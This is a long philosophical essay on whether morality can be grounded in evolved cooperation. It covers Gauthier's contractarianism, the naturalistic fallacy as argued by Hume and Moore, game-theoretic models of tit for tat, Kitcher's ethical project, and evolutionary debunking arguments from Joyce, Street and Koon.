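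Binmore also denies that we can call a society unjust from any standpoint outside our evolved norms. On his view, someone who objects to Ben's arrangement is using the norms of her own society. To change the arrangement, she has to find another equilibrium and persuade people to move to it. This is useful advice for reformers, but Binmore can identify morality with evolved cooperation only because he does not think morality has any further authority.

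### The wrong kind of reason

A landlord knows that a heater leaks carbon monoxide and says nothing. His tenant becomes seriously ill. According to Gauthier, the landlord broke a rule that his own interests gave him reason to accept. But most of us would say that he acted wrongly because of what he did to the tenant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Nicholas Southwood's version of this objection. If wrongdoing is a failure to serve one's own interests properly, the landlord has no reason to feel guilty. At most, he should be annoyed with himself, as he might be after a bad investment. In Kant's example of the honest shopkeeper, only the man's motive is prudential, whereas in Gauthier's theory the justification of the rule is prudential too.

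The philosopher Jan Narveson would reply that we are asking the wrong question. He holds that people accept morality because others could hurt them and everyone can gain from cooperating. He does not say that people care only about themselves, but moral rules also apply to people who feel no pity, so the rules need a basis that everyone has reason to accept. For example, a decent landlord would repair a broken heater because the tenant is suffering, even without a rule, but an indifferent landlord needs another reason to repair it.

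Narveson's answer gives an indifferent landlord a good reason to obey the rule, but it doesn't explain what was wrong with leaving the heater on. If the landlord were so powerful that he had nothing to gain from an agreement with his tenants, he would lose that reason, but poisoning them would be no better.

A contractarian can also point out that the theory already counts the tenant's interests, because tenants would not accept a contract without a rule against poisoning them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Kant's theory might face the same objection, because it appeals to the agent's own rationality. But Kant also required us to treat other people as ends, so the tenant matters more directly in his explanation than in a contractarian one, where her interests count only because the landlord needs her agreement.

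Gauthier's own response, in the last chapter of his book, is to describe a "liberal individual" whose feelings were shaped by living under fair rules. She can care about her partners for their own sake and feel guilty if she harms them. Self-interest explains why her society has the rules, much as selection can explain why people have sympathy, but it need not be her motive for following them. This answers the complaint that a contractarian can't make room for guilt, but it doesn't settle whether her guilt is justified. If she finds out that a rule has stopped benefiting her, she may still feel guilty about breaking it, and a contractarian has to say whether that feeling is now a mistake.

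Gauthier later changed the foundations of his theory. According to Uzan-Milofsky, he stopped defending the 1986 version in 1993. He came to think that the prisoner's dilemma was the wrong starting point, and that people who want to cooperate face an assurance game, in which each does best by cooperating as long as the others do too, so their problem is one of trust. His 2013 article "Twenty-Five On" also replaced the bargainers of the earlier theory, who try to get as much as possible, with rational cooperators, who don't want to leave any benefit of cooperation unused and choose among efficient outcomes by a principle called maximin proportionate gain.

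In Ann and Ben's repeated game, each gets 1 point a round without cooperation. The most either could get while leaving the other with 1 is 4⅓, so the largest possible gain is 3⅓. Steady cooperation gives each a gain of 2, or 60 percent of that maximum, while the unequal arrangement gives Ben 90 percent and Ann 15 percent. Gauthier's principle selects the outcome in which the smallest percentage is as large as possible, so it favours steady cooperation. He can therefore reject an arrangement that the folk theorem allows. His earlier principle gives the same result, because the fraction of the maximum that a person gains and the fraction she concedes always add up to one.

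The revision also makes the theory less open to the charge that it gives the wrong kind of reason, because a rational cooperator doesn't begin by asking how to get the most for herself. But Gauthier had set out to convince people who do begin with that question, and they can reject his new account of rationality. Uzan-Milofsky had made a similar criticism before 2013, arguing that Gauthier's idea of "full rationality" required people to pursue mutual advantage impartially, so the theory assumed the moral standards it was meant to derive.

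An evolutionary theorist could help Gauthier by arguing that selection produced people who already want to cooperate on fair terms. Gauthier would then not have to derive this willingness from self-interest. But he would need another argument to show that people ought to act on it, since someone who agrees that a rule benefits everyone can still ask whether following it is good, as in G. E. Moore's open question argument.

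## Whether an "ought" can follow from what evolved

Critics often say that anyone who calls tit for tat right because it evolves is committing the naturalistic fallacy. Curry (2006), in *Who's Afraid of the Naturalistic Fallacy?*, found eight different mistakes that go by this name, and recommended asking anyone who makes the accusation which one they mean. Someone who makes this claim about tit for tat could be making any of three of them: inferring what is right from what evolved, defining "right" as "evolved", or assuming that whatever is natural is good.

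### Hume's gap

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume complained that writers on morality move from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be the case without explaining how the second kind follows from the first. If someone argues that people ought to play tit for tat because it spreads when matches are long enough, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premise includes no claim about what anyone ought to do.

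We can fill the gap between what evolved and what people ought to do by adding the premise that people ought to follow whatever strategy spreads. The argument is then valid, but all of its moral content comes from that premise, which no simulation supports. Hume's point is that a moral conclusion needs a moral premise, which leaves open whether anyone can defend this one.

### Moore's open question

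Someone who defines "right" as "evolved" doesn't need an extra premise to conclude that what evolved is right, because that follows from the definition. G. E. Moore argued against definitions like this in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He argued that whatever definition of "good" we propose, we can still sensibly ask whether the thing it describes is good.

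One of G. E. Moore's examples is the proposal that "good" means "what we desire to desire". A man who wishes he were more ambitious may still wonder whether it is good to wish for that, which is different from wondering whether he wishes to wish for it. Similarly, if "right" meant "evolved", asking whether an evolved strategy is right would be the same as asking whether an evolved strategy evolved. But we can understand the first question and disagree about the answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, Henry Sidgwick had already used this argument against Jeremy Bentham and Herbert Spencer, but only in passing.

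### What is natural

People who assume that natural things are good may think that nature is a reliable guide to what is good, without defining "good" as "natural". Moore tested this assumption in his second chapter, *Naturalistic Ethics*, with the example of health. If health is the normal state of an organism, then Shakespeare's genius was unhealthy, because it was far from normal. We could instead call only good conditions "healthy", but then we could no longer identify healthy conditions from biology alone.

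Some natural tendencies are terrible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in several species a tendency to kill "step-children" is probably an adaptation. If men turned out to have inherited a similar tendency, nobody would conclude that they should act on it.

The assumption can also work in reverse, when people suspect that morality is a sham because it is unnatural. Adams (2012) reads Frans de Waal's work on apes and monkeys as an answer to this suspicion. De Waal's evidence is a good answer to anyone who thinks sympathy is artificially imposed on human nature. But it doesn't show that we should act on sympathy when it conflicts with, say, an equally natural desire for revenge.

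### How Spencer and Wilson invited the charge

Spencer, a nineteenth-century evolutionary moralist, wrote that conduct "gains ethical sanction" as people stop injuring one another and cooperate more. His reason was that peaceful cooperation belongs to the last stages of the evolution of conduct. In *Naturalistic Ethics*, Moore objected that Spencer had tried to prove only that such conduct was more evolved, but wrote as if he had proved it was better.

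Moore thought people made this mistake easily because they took "evolved" to mean "higher". In Darwin's theory, the fittest are only the fittest to survive. If the earth cooled, a species we consider far inferior to ourselves might outlive us. Spencer, by contrast, thought evolution was heading towards a goal, a long and rich life in a harmonious society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is inconsistent with Darwinism, in which evolution has no goal.

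Moore also acknowledged that Spencer had argued elsewhere that more evolved conduct is better only if life contains more pleasure than pain. This argument has a moral premise about pleasure, so it doesn't infer "good" from "evolved" alone. Spencer then had to defend that premise, and Moore thought he had defended it badly.

The biologist E. O. Wilson invited the charge again in 1975, when he proposed that ethics should be "removed temporarily from the hands of the philosophers and biologicized". Hume's objection doesn't apply to explaining why people make moral judgments, but Wilson also drew conclusions about how people should act. He argued, for example, that we ought not to endanger the human gene pool, because our genes came from a common pool and will return to one. Peter Singer's criticism, as Curry recounts it, is that this doesn't follow unless we also ought to protect the long-term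 survival of our genes, a premise Wilson neither stated nor defended. A couple who decide not to have children may reasonably ask why they should accept it.

### Which claims the objection affects

Of the four claims about evolved cooperation, the claim about origins does not depend on deriving an "ought" from what evolved. Someone who argues that selection for reciprocity produced guilt is explaining one fact by another, and needs evidence rather than a moral premise. Teehan and diCarlo (2004), who defend evolutionary ethics in *On the Naturalistic Fallacy*, report that Stephen Jay Gould thought evolutionary studies could do no more for ethics than explain how values arose.

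Calling evolved cooperation proto-morality is safe too, as long as this is only a classification. It becomes a problem if the speaker also means that such cooperation deserves our approval.

The objection does bear on the other two claims. If someone says that morality consists in evolved cooperation, we can ask Moore's question about it. If someone says that it justifies moral rules, we can ask for Hume's missing premise.

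### Always defecting evolves too

Some people are tired of hearing about the naturalistic fallacy, and may suspect that philosophers are protecting their territory. But there is a way to make the objection without Hume or Moore, using only the standard payoffs. Suppose the chance of another round is 0.9. A single newcomer to a population of tit-for-tat players or of defectors would get these scores in an average match:

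| Newcomer's rule | Among tit-for-tat players, who score 30 | Among defectors, who score 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 |
| Defect first, then copy the other player | 26.3 | 10 |

Whether everyone in a population plays tit for tat or everyone always defects, no newcomer does better than the residents. But in each population, one other rule does equally well and can become more common by chance. If tit for tat is right because it can last once it is common, then always defecting is right for the same reason, so anyone who calls only tit for tat moral must be using some other standard.

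A defender might take that standard from the models and say that the right strategy is the one that wins from more starting points. But which strategy wins from more of them depends on the chance of another round. With these numbers, tit for tat takes over if it starts with more than 1/17 of the population, so about 94 percent of possible mixtures of the two strategies end in cooperation. If the chance of another round is 0.55 instead, tit for tat has to start with more than 9/13 of the population, and about 69 percent of mixtures end in defection. By this standard, it would be right to cheat customers in an airport shop, because few of them come back, even though it would be wrong in a village shop.

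Competition between groups could favour tit for tat, because a group whose members get 30 points each could outgrow a group whose members get 10. But a group might grow even faster if its members cooperated with one another and robbed their neighbours.

Most people who prefer tit for tat probably do so because everyone is better off with 3 points a round than with 1. This is a reasonable standard on which contractarians have built theories, but selection in these models doesn't depend on it. A strategy spreads if it scores more than others in the same population, even if everyone could do much better under a different arrangement. A lone reciprocator with 9 points can't spread among defectors with 10 each, although they could all have had 30 by cooperating.

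The argument shows that being able to evolve does not make one strategy better than the other. Tit for tat could still be moral, and mutual benefit could still be the right standard.

### Curry's Humean reply

Curry can accept nearly all of this, because he counts a desire as moral only if it promotes the common good. Tit for tat would pass this test, and always defecting would fail it. In his thesis, Curry describes his theory as an account of what values are, not an attempt to derive an "ought" from biology.

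The theory builds on Hume's view that our passions determine what we want and reason can only work out how to get it. For example, if you want to punish cheats and Derek cheated, you ought to punish Derek. This "ought" depends on your desire as well as on the fact that Derek cheated, so the argument doesn't derive an "ought" from an "is" alone. Curry adds that evolution explains why we have such desires. In his view, values are the goals of our evolved motives, and moral values are the goals of motives that evolved for cooperation.

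This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that Hume refuted every attempt to connect morality with human nature, since Hume made that connection himself. Curry is less convincing about Moore. He writes that Moore, like Hume, thought goodness was in the mind, and that by "natural" Moore meant properties of the external world. But in *Naturalistic Ethics*, Moore includes the subject matter of psychology in nature, and writes that saying good is a feeling commits the naturalistic fallacy, because we can always ask whether the feeling is good. Moore's argument may fail, but he meant it to apply to views like Curry's.

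Christine Korsgaard makes a related objection, that explaining our moral feelings doesn't tell us what justifies moral demands on us. Curry replies by comparing moral values to sweetness. Some foods taste sweet to us because we evolved to enjoy sugar. It would make no sense to accept this explanation and then ask whether honey is really sweet, because nothing is sweet apart from how it tastes. He thinks it is just as senseless to ask whether our moral values are really good. Justification has to stop somewhere, as Hume showed with the example of a man who exercises for his health and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful. The man can give no further reason for hating pain.

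The analogy with sweetness fits only some of what we say about morality. Certain berries make lemons taste sweet for a while, and someone who has eaten them may say that the lemon is sweet to her. But if a drug made a man feel that there was nothing wrong with betraying his friends, we wouldn't say that betrayal had become all right for him. Curry could agree, because betrayal would still damage the common good. But he would then be judging betrayal by its effects on other people, whatever the man felt about it, and there is no similar standard for sweetness.

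Desires can also conflict. A woman may want to punish Derek because he cheated and also want to let him off because he is her brother. Both desires could have evolved for cooperation, the first for reciprocity and the second for helping kin. Other natural desires, such as greed, may conflict with both. Curry can tell her which desires are moral, but she also wants to know which to act on. If "ought" always depends on a desire, she has a different "ought" for each desire.

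### Water and H2O

Moore's argument has a weakness because two terms can refer to the same thing even when their meanings don't show it. In 1780, chemists could sensibly ask whether water was a compound of the two gases we call hydrogen and oxygen. The question was open because the meaning of "water" didn't settle it, yet water was H2O all along. Since the 1980s, philosophers such as Richard Boyd, David Brink and Nicholas Sturgeon have argued that moral properties might also be natural properties, even if we can't learn this from the meanings of moral words.

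The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection to Moore, based on the paradox of analysis, that definitions can be informative. If we could reject a definition whenever it told us something we might have doubted, only trivial definitions would be left. An open question may therefore show only that we don't yet fully understand a concept.

These are good reasons not to treat Moore's argument as a proof. A difference in meaning between "morality" and "evolved cooperation" doesn't refute the claim that morality consists in evolved cooperation. But the reply shows only that the two could be the same thing, whereas chemists had evidence that water is H₂O. Its composition explained why burning hydrogen produces water and why an electric current can split it again. What comparable evidence could show that morality is evolved cooperation?

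One way to test a claim that "right" is the same as some evolved property is to check it against cases where we are confident about right and wrong. "Right" can't be the same as "able to last under selection", because always defecting has that property. "Mutually beneficial cooperation" fits our judgments much better, but it includes the arrangement in which Ben exploits Ann every other round, and it leaves out people who have nothing to offer. A defender could add conditions to deal with these cases, but he would be choosing those conditions by moral judgment rather than by looking at which strategies evolved.

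Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a further difficulty in the early 1990s. Suppose explorers find a planet where people use the word "water" for a clear liquid in their rivers that isn't H2O. We would say that their word means something different from ours. Suppose they also use "right" for whatever makes their group stronger, while we use it for whatever is fair. They praise people for doing what is "right" and feel guilty when they fail to do it themselves. Most of us would say that they disagree with us about what is right. But the theory seems to imply that we are talking about different things, as with "water". Defenders have to explain why the two cases seem to differ, perhaps by pointing out that both groups use "right" to decide what to do.

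### Kitcher's Ethical Project

In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Philip Kitcher tried another way to derive standards from history. He argued that our ancestors already cared about one another to some extent, as chimpanzees do, but often failed to respond to one another's needs. These "altruism failures", as Kitcher calls them, led to quarrels, and group members had to spend a lot of time making peace. At least 50,000 years ago, people began to discuss such failures and agree on rules to prevent them.

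Kitcher does not think evolved cooperation was enough for morality. In *Afterthoughts* (2012), a reply to critics, he writes that evolutionary game theory may explain how "nice behavior" became more common. But people who behave nicely may not reflect on what they do or judge it by rules, and he wanted to explain how humans came to reflect and judge in this way.

His next step bears on Hume. If ethics began as a way to remedy altruism failures, then remedying them is its function, and a change in the rules counts as progress if it helps ethics do this better. Ethics can also acquire other functions over time. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Ethical Project* explains, Kitcher then defines ethical truths as rules that people adopt as they make progress and keep through an indefinite series of further progressive changes. On this view, progress is not defined as the discovery of moral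 truths that already exist. As Smith stresses in *Function and Truth in Ethics*, Kitcher denies that the function of ethics is to find the truth.

This gives Kitcher an answer to the argument from always defecting. A strategy that never helps anyone is a constant altruism failure, so rules against it help ethics perform its function. We already judge other things by their functions. A knife is for cutting, so a blunt knife is a bad one, and nobody objects that this derives an "ought" from an "is". But a thumbscrew also has a function. A better thumbscrew causes more pain, and we may think that nobody ought to make one. To get from the function of ethics to what we ought to do, Kitcher needs a reason why we should want ethics to perform that function.

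Buchanan, in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, argues that Kitcher also describes the function of ethics in two ways, sometimes as remedying altruism failures to avoid the social problems they cause, and sometimes as simply remedying them. A village that neglects a family too weak to cause trouble may have nothing to correct if ethics exists to avoid quarrels, but it is failing badly if ethics exists to make people respond to one another's needs. The second description fits Kitcher's hope for a morality that includes everyone, but his story about peacemaking gives more support to the first.

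It is hard to choose between the two functions by looking at history, because people have used ethics for many purposes. Kitcher accepts that early groups were fairly equal and that hierarchies grew over roughly the last ten thousand years, after people domesticated animals and their societies became larger. He suggests we can see this change as a distortion of the ethical project. But a king's adviser might see it as progress, because rules about obedience helped large societies hold together. We have good reason to side with Kitcher, but it comes from our concern for the people at the bottom, not from the order in which the two functions appeared.

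Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, doubt that history will contain enough long-term progress for Kitcher's purposes. Kitcher counts a rule as true if it survives an indefinite series of improvements, but few rules may do so if people keep gaining good ones and losing them again. Kitcher later revised his account of the history. In the abstract of his lecture *Ethics as a Human Project*, he names his emphasis on altruism and on linguistic exchange as his main errors. He kept the view that the central questions are what ethical progress is and how to make it more reliably.

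### Advice for people who already have aims

The least ambitious reply starts from aims that people already have instead of trying to find aims in evolution. In Curry's example, a traveller who wants to get to Grand Central Station ought to take the number 4 train if it goes there. Similarly, someone who wants to keep a cooperative partner, and expects to meet him again many times, has good reason to return his cooperation and to make it clear that she won't put up with cheating. Binmore's advice that reformers should look for another equilibrium also starts from aims they already have.

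Even Moore accepted in *Naturalistic Ethics* that evolutionary theory might help us discover what we can achieve and how to achieve it, though he thought this was a humble role. The gap between "is" and "ought" doesn't matter here, because a person's aim supplies the missing premise.

Advice about how to get what we want justifies a rule only to people with the right aim, and only in the right circumstances. It gives Hume's sensible knave a reason to be honest with regular customers, but not with a stranger who will never find out. In the models, if he meets people who always cooperate, he can score more by exploiting them than by playing tit for tat. Moral rules are supposed to apply to him even if he doesn't care about the people he cheats, which is why Kant thought that morality could not consist entirely of such advice.

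The advice can still be valuable when the aim is moral. In a theory described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that we evolved to include outsiders in our moral concern or shut them out depending on our surroundings, and that we become hostile when we see signs that outsiders threaten us with violence, disease or competition. If they are right, someone who wants people to treat refugees decently should try to reduce both real threats and false rumours of them. A politician who wants to win votes by turning people against refugees can use the same theory to choose which rumours to spread.

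## Whether an origin in selection for cooperation undermines moral beliefs

Showing that reciprocity evolved doesn't prove that it is right, but evolution might still give us reason to distrust the moral beliefs we already have. Philosophers call arguments for such distrust evolutionary debunking arguments. Many of these arguments start from the claim that selection gave us a moral sense because it helped our ancestors cooperate.

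### When a belief's origin matters

Rejecting a belief just because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Suppose a man believes that smoking is bad for him because his grandmother, who hated the smell, told him so when he was five. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that smoking is harmless. His grandmother had a poor reason for saying it, but the belief is true, and he may have read the medical evidence since.

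Sometimes, though, learning where a belief came from is a good reason to give it up. *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?* (McKay, 2023) gives the example of someone who thinks a wall is green because it looks green, but also believes she is red-green colour-blind. A red wall might have looked the same to her, so the wall's appearance is no longer a good reason to think it is green, even though her colour-blindness doesn't show that it is some other colour. Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater. A rebutting defeater would be evidence that the wall isn't green, such as the label on the paint tin.

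Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, assumes that people may trust their moral intuitions until they learn something that casts doubt on them. A debunker who accepts this has to show that learning how morality evolved gives us a reason to doubt our moral intuitions, just as learning that you are colour-blind gives you a reason to doubt your judgments about colour. She doesn't have to demand proof that our moral sense is reliable, which would be unfair, since we can't prove that our eyes and ears are reliable without using them.

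### Ruse and Wilson, Joyce, and Street

The worry is as old as Darwin's account of conscience. When he suggested that people reared like hive bees would think it a duty to kill their brothers, the reviewer Frances Cobbe warned that the triumph of his theory would sound "the knell of the virtue of mankind". In 1986, the philosopher Michael Ruse called morality "a collective illusion foisted upon us by our genes", and he and E. O. Wilson defended a similar conclusion together. Their argument goes roughly like this:

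1. When we call an act wrong, we assume that it is objectively wrong, whatever anyone thinks of it.
2. Selection explains why we assume this, because people who felt bound by objective rules cooperated better.
3. This explanation works whether or not there are any objective rules.
4. So we have no good reason to believe in objective rules, and our moral beliefs, which assume them, are unjustified.

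Someone who thinks that moral judgments never claimed to be objective can stop at the first step. Richard Joyce's argument doesn't need that step. He asks us to imagine that you believe Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo, and then discover that someone once slipped you a pill that makes people believe this. Another pill would have made you believe that he won. Napoleon did lose, but you should stop trusting your belief until you have checked it. Joyce thinks that evolution has put us in a similar position about morality:

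1. We can fully explain why people have moral beliefs without supposing that any of these beliefs are true.
2. Moral truths are therefore unnecessary for explaining our beliefs, just as witches are unnecessary for explaining why people believed in witches.
3. We should not believe in things that explain nothing.
4. So we should suspend judgment about moral truths.

Mogensen objects to the third step, which is about explanation. Astronomers reasonably believe in stars so far away that their light can't have reached us, although these stars explain nothing we observe. He also agrees with the philosopher Elliott Sober that moral claims were never meant to explain why people think as they do. This is a good objection, but the pill example doesn't depend on that step. In that example, you should distrust your belief about Waterloo because its cause had nothing to do with the battle.

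Sharon Street's argument, published in 2006, is a dilemma for moral realists, who believe in moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes:

1. Selection has had a great influence on our moral beliefs.
2. Either it favoured these beliefs because they were true, or it favoured them for reasons unconnected with their truth.
3. If a realist says that it favoured them because they were true, she has to reject a better scientific explanation, which is that they made our ancestors behave in ways that left more descendants.
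4. If she says that there was no connection, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our beliefs were true, and we have no reason to think that it happened.
5. So she must reject the best science or give up her claim to moral knowledge.

For example, parents who believed that they ought to feed their children would have had more surviving children whether or not the belief was true. Street's solution is to give up realism and keep our moral beliefs. (Realists who offer a third-factor reply deny that there would be any coincidence, because they think one fact explains both why we hold these beliefs and why they are largely true.)

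### Koon's argument from cooperation

Debunkers often say that selection shaped our moral sense for survival rather than truth. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, points out that this can't be the relevant contrast, because everything that selection favours helps organisms survive or reproduce, including eyes. We have to ask how a trait helped. Eyes helped by showing our ancestors what was around them, while the moral sense helped by making them cooperate. The argument then runs:

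1. We have good reason to think that selection favoured our moral sense mainly for something other than producing true moral beliefs, namely promoting cooperation.
2. If moral realism is true, this history is evidence that our moral sense is unreliable, unless we can check its results in some other way.
3. We have no other way to check them.
4. If the independent evidence suggests that a source of beliefs is unreliable, we are not justified in holding those beliefs.
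5. So if moral realism is true, our moral beliefs are unjustified.

Koon supports this with a story. Explorers from Earth meet the Transarcturians, who are very much like us but refuse to enter certain forests. Their ambassador can give no reason except that the forests are forbidden. The explorers find lead under the trees and suspect that it was once radioactive thorium. The radiation would have caused mutations in the Transarcturians' eggs and sperm, so selection would have favoured genes that made them stay away, and they came to feel this as a duty. Koon thinks that once the Transarcturians hear this explanation, they are no longer justified in believing that the forests are forbidden, and that our own moral beliefs are no better justified.

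The two cases differ because the ambassador can't say what is wrong with entering the forests, whereas someone who condemns torture can point to the victim's pain. Koon could reply that we count the pain as a reason against torture only because of our moral sense.

Koon argues that selection for cooperation is evidence that our moral beliefs are unreliable, because things made for one job are usually bad at most others. A heart, for example, pumps blood well but can't do arithmetic. In another of Koon's examples, a physicist gives Pete a clicking box and tells him that it detects "morphic resonance fields". Pete then learns that the manufacturer built it as a metronome. He should stop trusting it as a detector, even though he has no idea what these fields are. Koon uses this example against Katia Vavova, who objected that we can't tell whether our moral beliefs are likely to be mistaken if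 we can't assume anything about what morality is like.

Pete has gained higher-order evidence, or evidence about how reliable we are at judging something. Koon argues that we must respond to such evidence without relying on the source in question. Suppose a colleague tells Alex that she put a drug in his coffee that makes half the people who take it hallucinate geese. On the way home he sees three geese in a field. He can't use the fact that the geese look real to conclude that the drug hasn't affected him. Koon thinks realists make the same mistake if they say that morality is obviously about cooperation, so a moral sense that evolved for cooperation should get it right. The link to cooperation seems obvious to them only because of their moral sense, whose reliability is in question.

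Koon thinks this independence requirement is the weakest part of the argument. The philosopher Thomas Kelly thinks we should weigh all our evidence together. If he is right, a realist may weigh her conviction that torture is wrong against what she has learned about evolution, and she could reasonably keep that conviction.

### A problem for defenders of proto-morality

These arguments create a difficulty for anyone who believes in independent moral truths and also sees evolved cooperation as proto-morality. To defend the second view, she may try to show that gratitude, guilt and our ideas of fairness grew out of reciprocity. But the more moral beliefs she explains this way, the more she supports the debunker's first premise. If reciprocity explains all of them, she need not suppose that anyone ever recognised a moral truth.

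She can avoid this by claiming only that sympathy came before moral judgment and contributed to it. McKay takes up Guy Kahane's point that almost every justified belief depends partly on causes unrelated to its truth. You believe that a table is red partly because the lights are on, and they would be on whatever colour the table was. Debunkers therefore have to show that selection shaped our moral beliefs so heavily that nothing else could have guided them towards the truth. The claim about sympathy doesn't imply this, though the claim that morality is just reciprocity with memory and language added comes much closer.

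### Who escapes

Scarfone (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and the Folk/Theoretical Distinction*, distinguishes arguments against a theory of morality from arguments against all justified moral belief. Joyce's argument is against all justified moral belief, while Street's affects only realists. As a constructivist, Street thinks that moral truths depend on what we value. If selection shaped what we value, it also helped shape the moral truths, so it is no coincidence that our beliefs often match them. But on this view, other creatures could have had very different moral truths. If rational bees valued nothing that counted against killing their brothers, a constructivist may have to say that they ought to kill them.

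Contractarians can respond differently, because we can find out whether a rule is to everyone's advantage without consulting our moral sense. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, we only have to compare 3 points a round with 1. Contractarians can therefore reject Koon's premise that we have no other way to check our moral beliefs. They can even expect a moral sense that evolved for cooperation to be a reasonably good guide, though it might mislead Ann if it made her feel that she ought to let Ben exploit her every other round.

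A debunker may argue that if contractarianism appeals to us because we evolved to like fair exchange, its appeal is no evidence that it is true. Selim Berker raised a similar problem for constructivists. Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, replies that nobody knows enough about the psychology behind constructivism to debunk it. Gauthier has a better answer, because his argument doesn't rely on anyone's feelings about fairness.

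### Whether the argument undermines itself

Debunkers rely on principles about what we ought to believe, such as that we should give up beliefs that come from an unreliable source. But selection may have shaped our ideas about good evidence too. If evolution gives us reason to doubt that cruelty is wrong, it may give us just as much reason to doubt the debunker's principle.

Koon replies that scientists know very little about how our ideas about evidence evolved, so this objection lacks the support that the argument about morality has. But Koon doesn't want to rely on this reply for long. Our ideas about evidence may have evolved because they helped our ancestors form true beliefs about their surroundings, or because they helped groups agree. Either way, selection would not have favoured true beliefs about evidence itself.

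Koon also replies that the objection proves too much. Suppose Eric forms opinions on several difficult moral questions and then learns that he has taken a drug that distorts all his judgments about what people ought to do or believe. He should suspend those opinions. Yet by the objection's reasoning he could keep them, because the drug also casts doubt on his judgment that he ought to suspend them. Koon concludes that doubts about the debunker's principle add to what we have to doubt without restoring our moral beliefs.

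This is a good answer to realists who hope to rescue their moral beliefs in this way, but it creates a problem for some debunkers. Anyone who thinks there are objective truths about what we ought to believe, but none about what we ought to do, may have to suspend judgment about her own argument. Koon accepts this and points out that most debunkers don't hold that combination of views. Street, for example, is a constructivist about evidence as well as morality. If the evolutionary evidence turns out as Koon expects, people who accept the argument against moral realism will have to give up objective truths about evidence as well.

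### Whether reflection can correct evolved beliefs

William FitzPatrick argues that we can train the abilities we inherited from our ancestors and use them to discover truths our ancestors didn't need. We did this with quantum theory, and he thinks we can do it in ethics too. In his example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you believe that human trafficking is wrong because it causes great suffering and violates its victims' dignity. If these features do make it wrong, then you believe that it is wrong because you have recognised why it is. The debunker can't simply assume that selection explains your belief instead, because whether we can recognise moral truths is the question at issue.

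McKay answers that moral reasoning has to start from some idea of what makes things wrong, and that selection has shaped those starting ideas. Without one, you couldn't decide that suffering makes trafficking wrong. McKay compares FitzPatrick to a lab assistant who tells a scientist not to worry about inaccurate data, because careful thought will lead to the right conclusions anyway. The scientist may discover by thinking carefully that some of the data are inconsistent, but can't work out what accurate measurements would have shown.

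FitzPatrick objects that this argument assumes our moral beliefs are mostly rubbish. McKay replies that it assumes only that their starting points are probably misleading, and that mathematics and science differ because they had better ones. Primates who reasoned badly about numbers or causes would have died younger, so selection favoured fairly accurate basic beliefs about both. Scarfone takes a middle position and argues that debunkers have shown only that we can't justify a moral theory by inferring it from untrained judgments alone. This leaves room for FitzPatrick's view, but he still has to say what else the theory would be based on. Physicists had experiments to guide them when they gave up their untrained ideas about motion, and he would need something that does the same for ethics.

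FitzPatrick could instead start from beliefs that selection didn't produce. Russ Shafer-Landau suggests the belief that all people have equal moral value, which gives no clear advantage to those who hold it. McKay thinks such beliefs are no more reliable. Selection, genetic or cultural, is the only process we know of that could make a basic ability to recognise truths common, so we have no reason to expect a moral intuition to be accurate if selection didn't produce it.

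This reply weakens the evolutionary part of the argument. If moral intuitions are suspect whether or not selection shaped them, then learning that they evolved for cooperation makes little difference. Realists would still have to explain how anyone could discover moral truths that don't depend on us, even if morality had no evolutionary history.

### Whether an ultimate explanation leaves room for truth

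Mogensen argues that Ruse and Joyce confuse ultimate and proximate explanation. One of his examples of an ultimate explanation is that black-headed gulls remove empty eggshells from their nests because the white lining attracts predators. This explanation leaves out how a gull finds the shell, but we can't conclude that the gull doesn't see it. Similarly, selection may explain, without mentioning moral truths, why people tend to condemn cheating, but a person who condemns a particular cheat could still be responding to such a truth. Joyce's claim that we can fully explain moral beliefs without moral truths therefore needs support from psychology as well as evolutionary history.

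*The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* develops a related objection with an example from Sober. Suppose a school admits children to a class only if they can read at a certain level. This explains why everyone in the class can read that well, but not how Katie, one of the children, learned to read. Selection likewise explains why the world contains people who believe that they should return favours, rather than people who don't. It doesn't explain why any one of them believes it, and that person may have an excellent reason for the belief. Joyce's pill, by contrast, directly causes a particular person's belief.

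A debunker can reply that people inherit the tendencies that selection favours. If Katie had inherited a strong tendency to feel that she owed people favours, that tendency would partly explain her own belief, and moral truth would play no part in that explanation. But how much it explains depends on what else influenced her belief, so the debunker has to study living people as well as their ancestors.

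Koon's argument is less open to this objection because it uses evolutionary history as evidence about reliability, not as a rival explanation. Pete learns only what the manufacturer built the box to do, but that still gives him reason to doubt that it detects anything. Koon admits that such evidence can lose its force when we know more. For example, trees evolved bark for protection, so we wouldn't expect it to cure headaches, but willow bark contains salicin, from which chemists derived aspirin. A realist would need similar knowledge of how our moral sense works, but Koon's independence requirement rules out using moral intuitions to get it.

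### How much of morality the models explain

Debunkers make claims about moral beliefs, but the players in models of reciprocity don't have any. Mogensen therefore looks for evidence instead in emotional tendencies that we share with chimpanzees and in competition between human groups whose norms helped their members cooperate.

The models also fit only some of our moral beliefs. They fit the belief that we should return favours and refuse to help cheats, but not the belief that we owe something to a stranger who can never repay us, or that everyone's interests count equally. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use a similar gap to defend utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever is best for everyone, counting each person equally. They argue that selection explains away our belief in special duties to family and friends, while impartial concern comes from reason.

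FitzPatrick replies that someone could tell a debunking story about impartial concern too. The story could start from the indiscriminate sympathy that may also explain gifts to UNICEF, and add that utilitarians have just extended this sympathy by reasoning consistently. This is possible, but the story depends on sympathy in small groups, so models of reciprocity alone can't support it.

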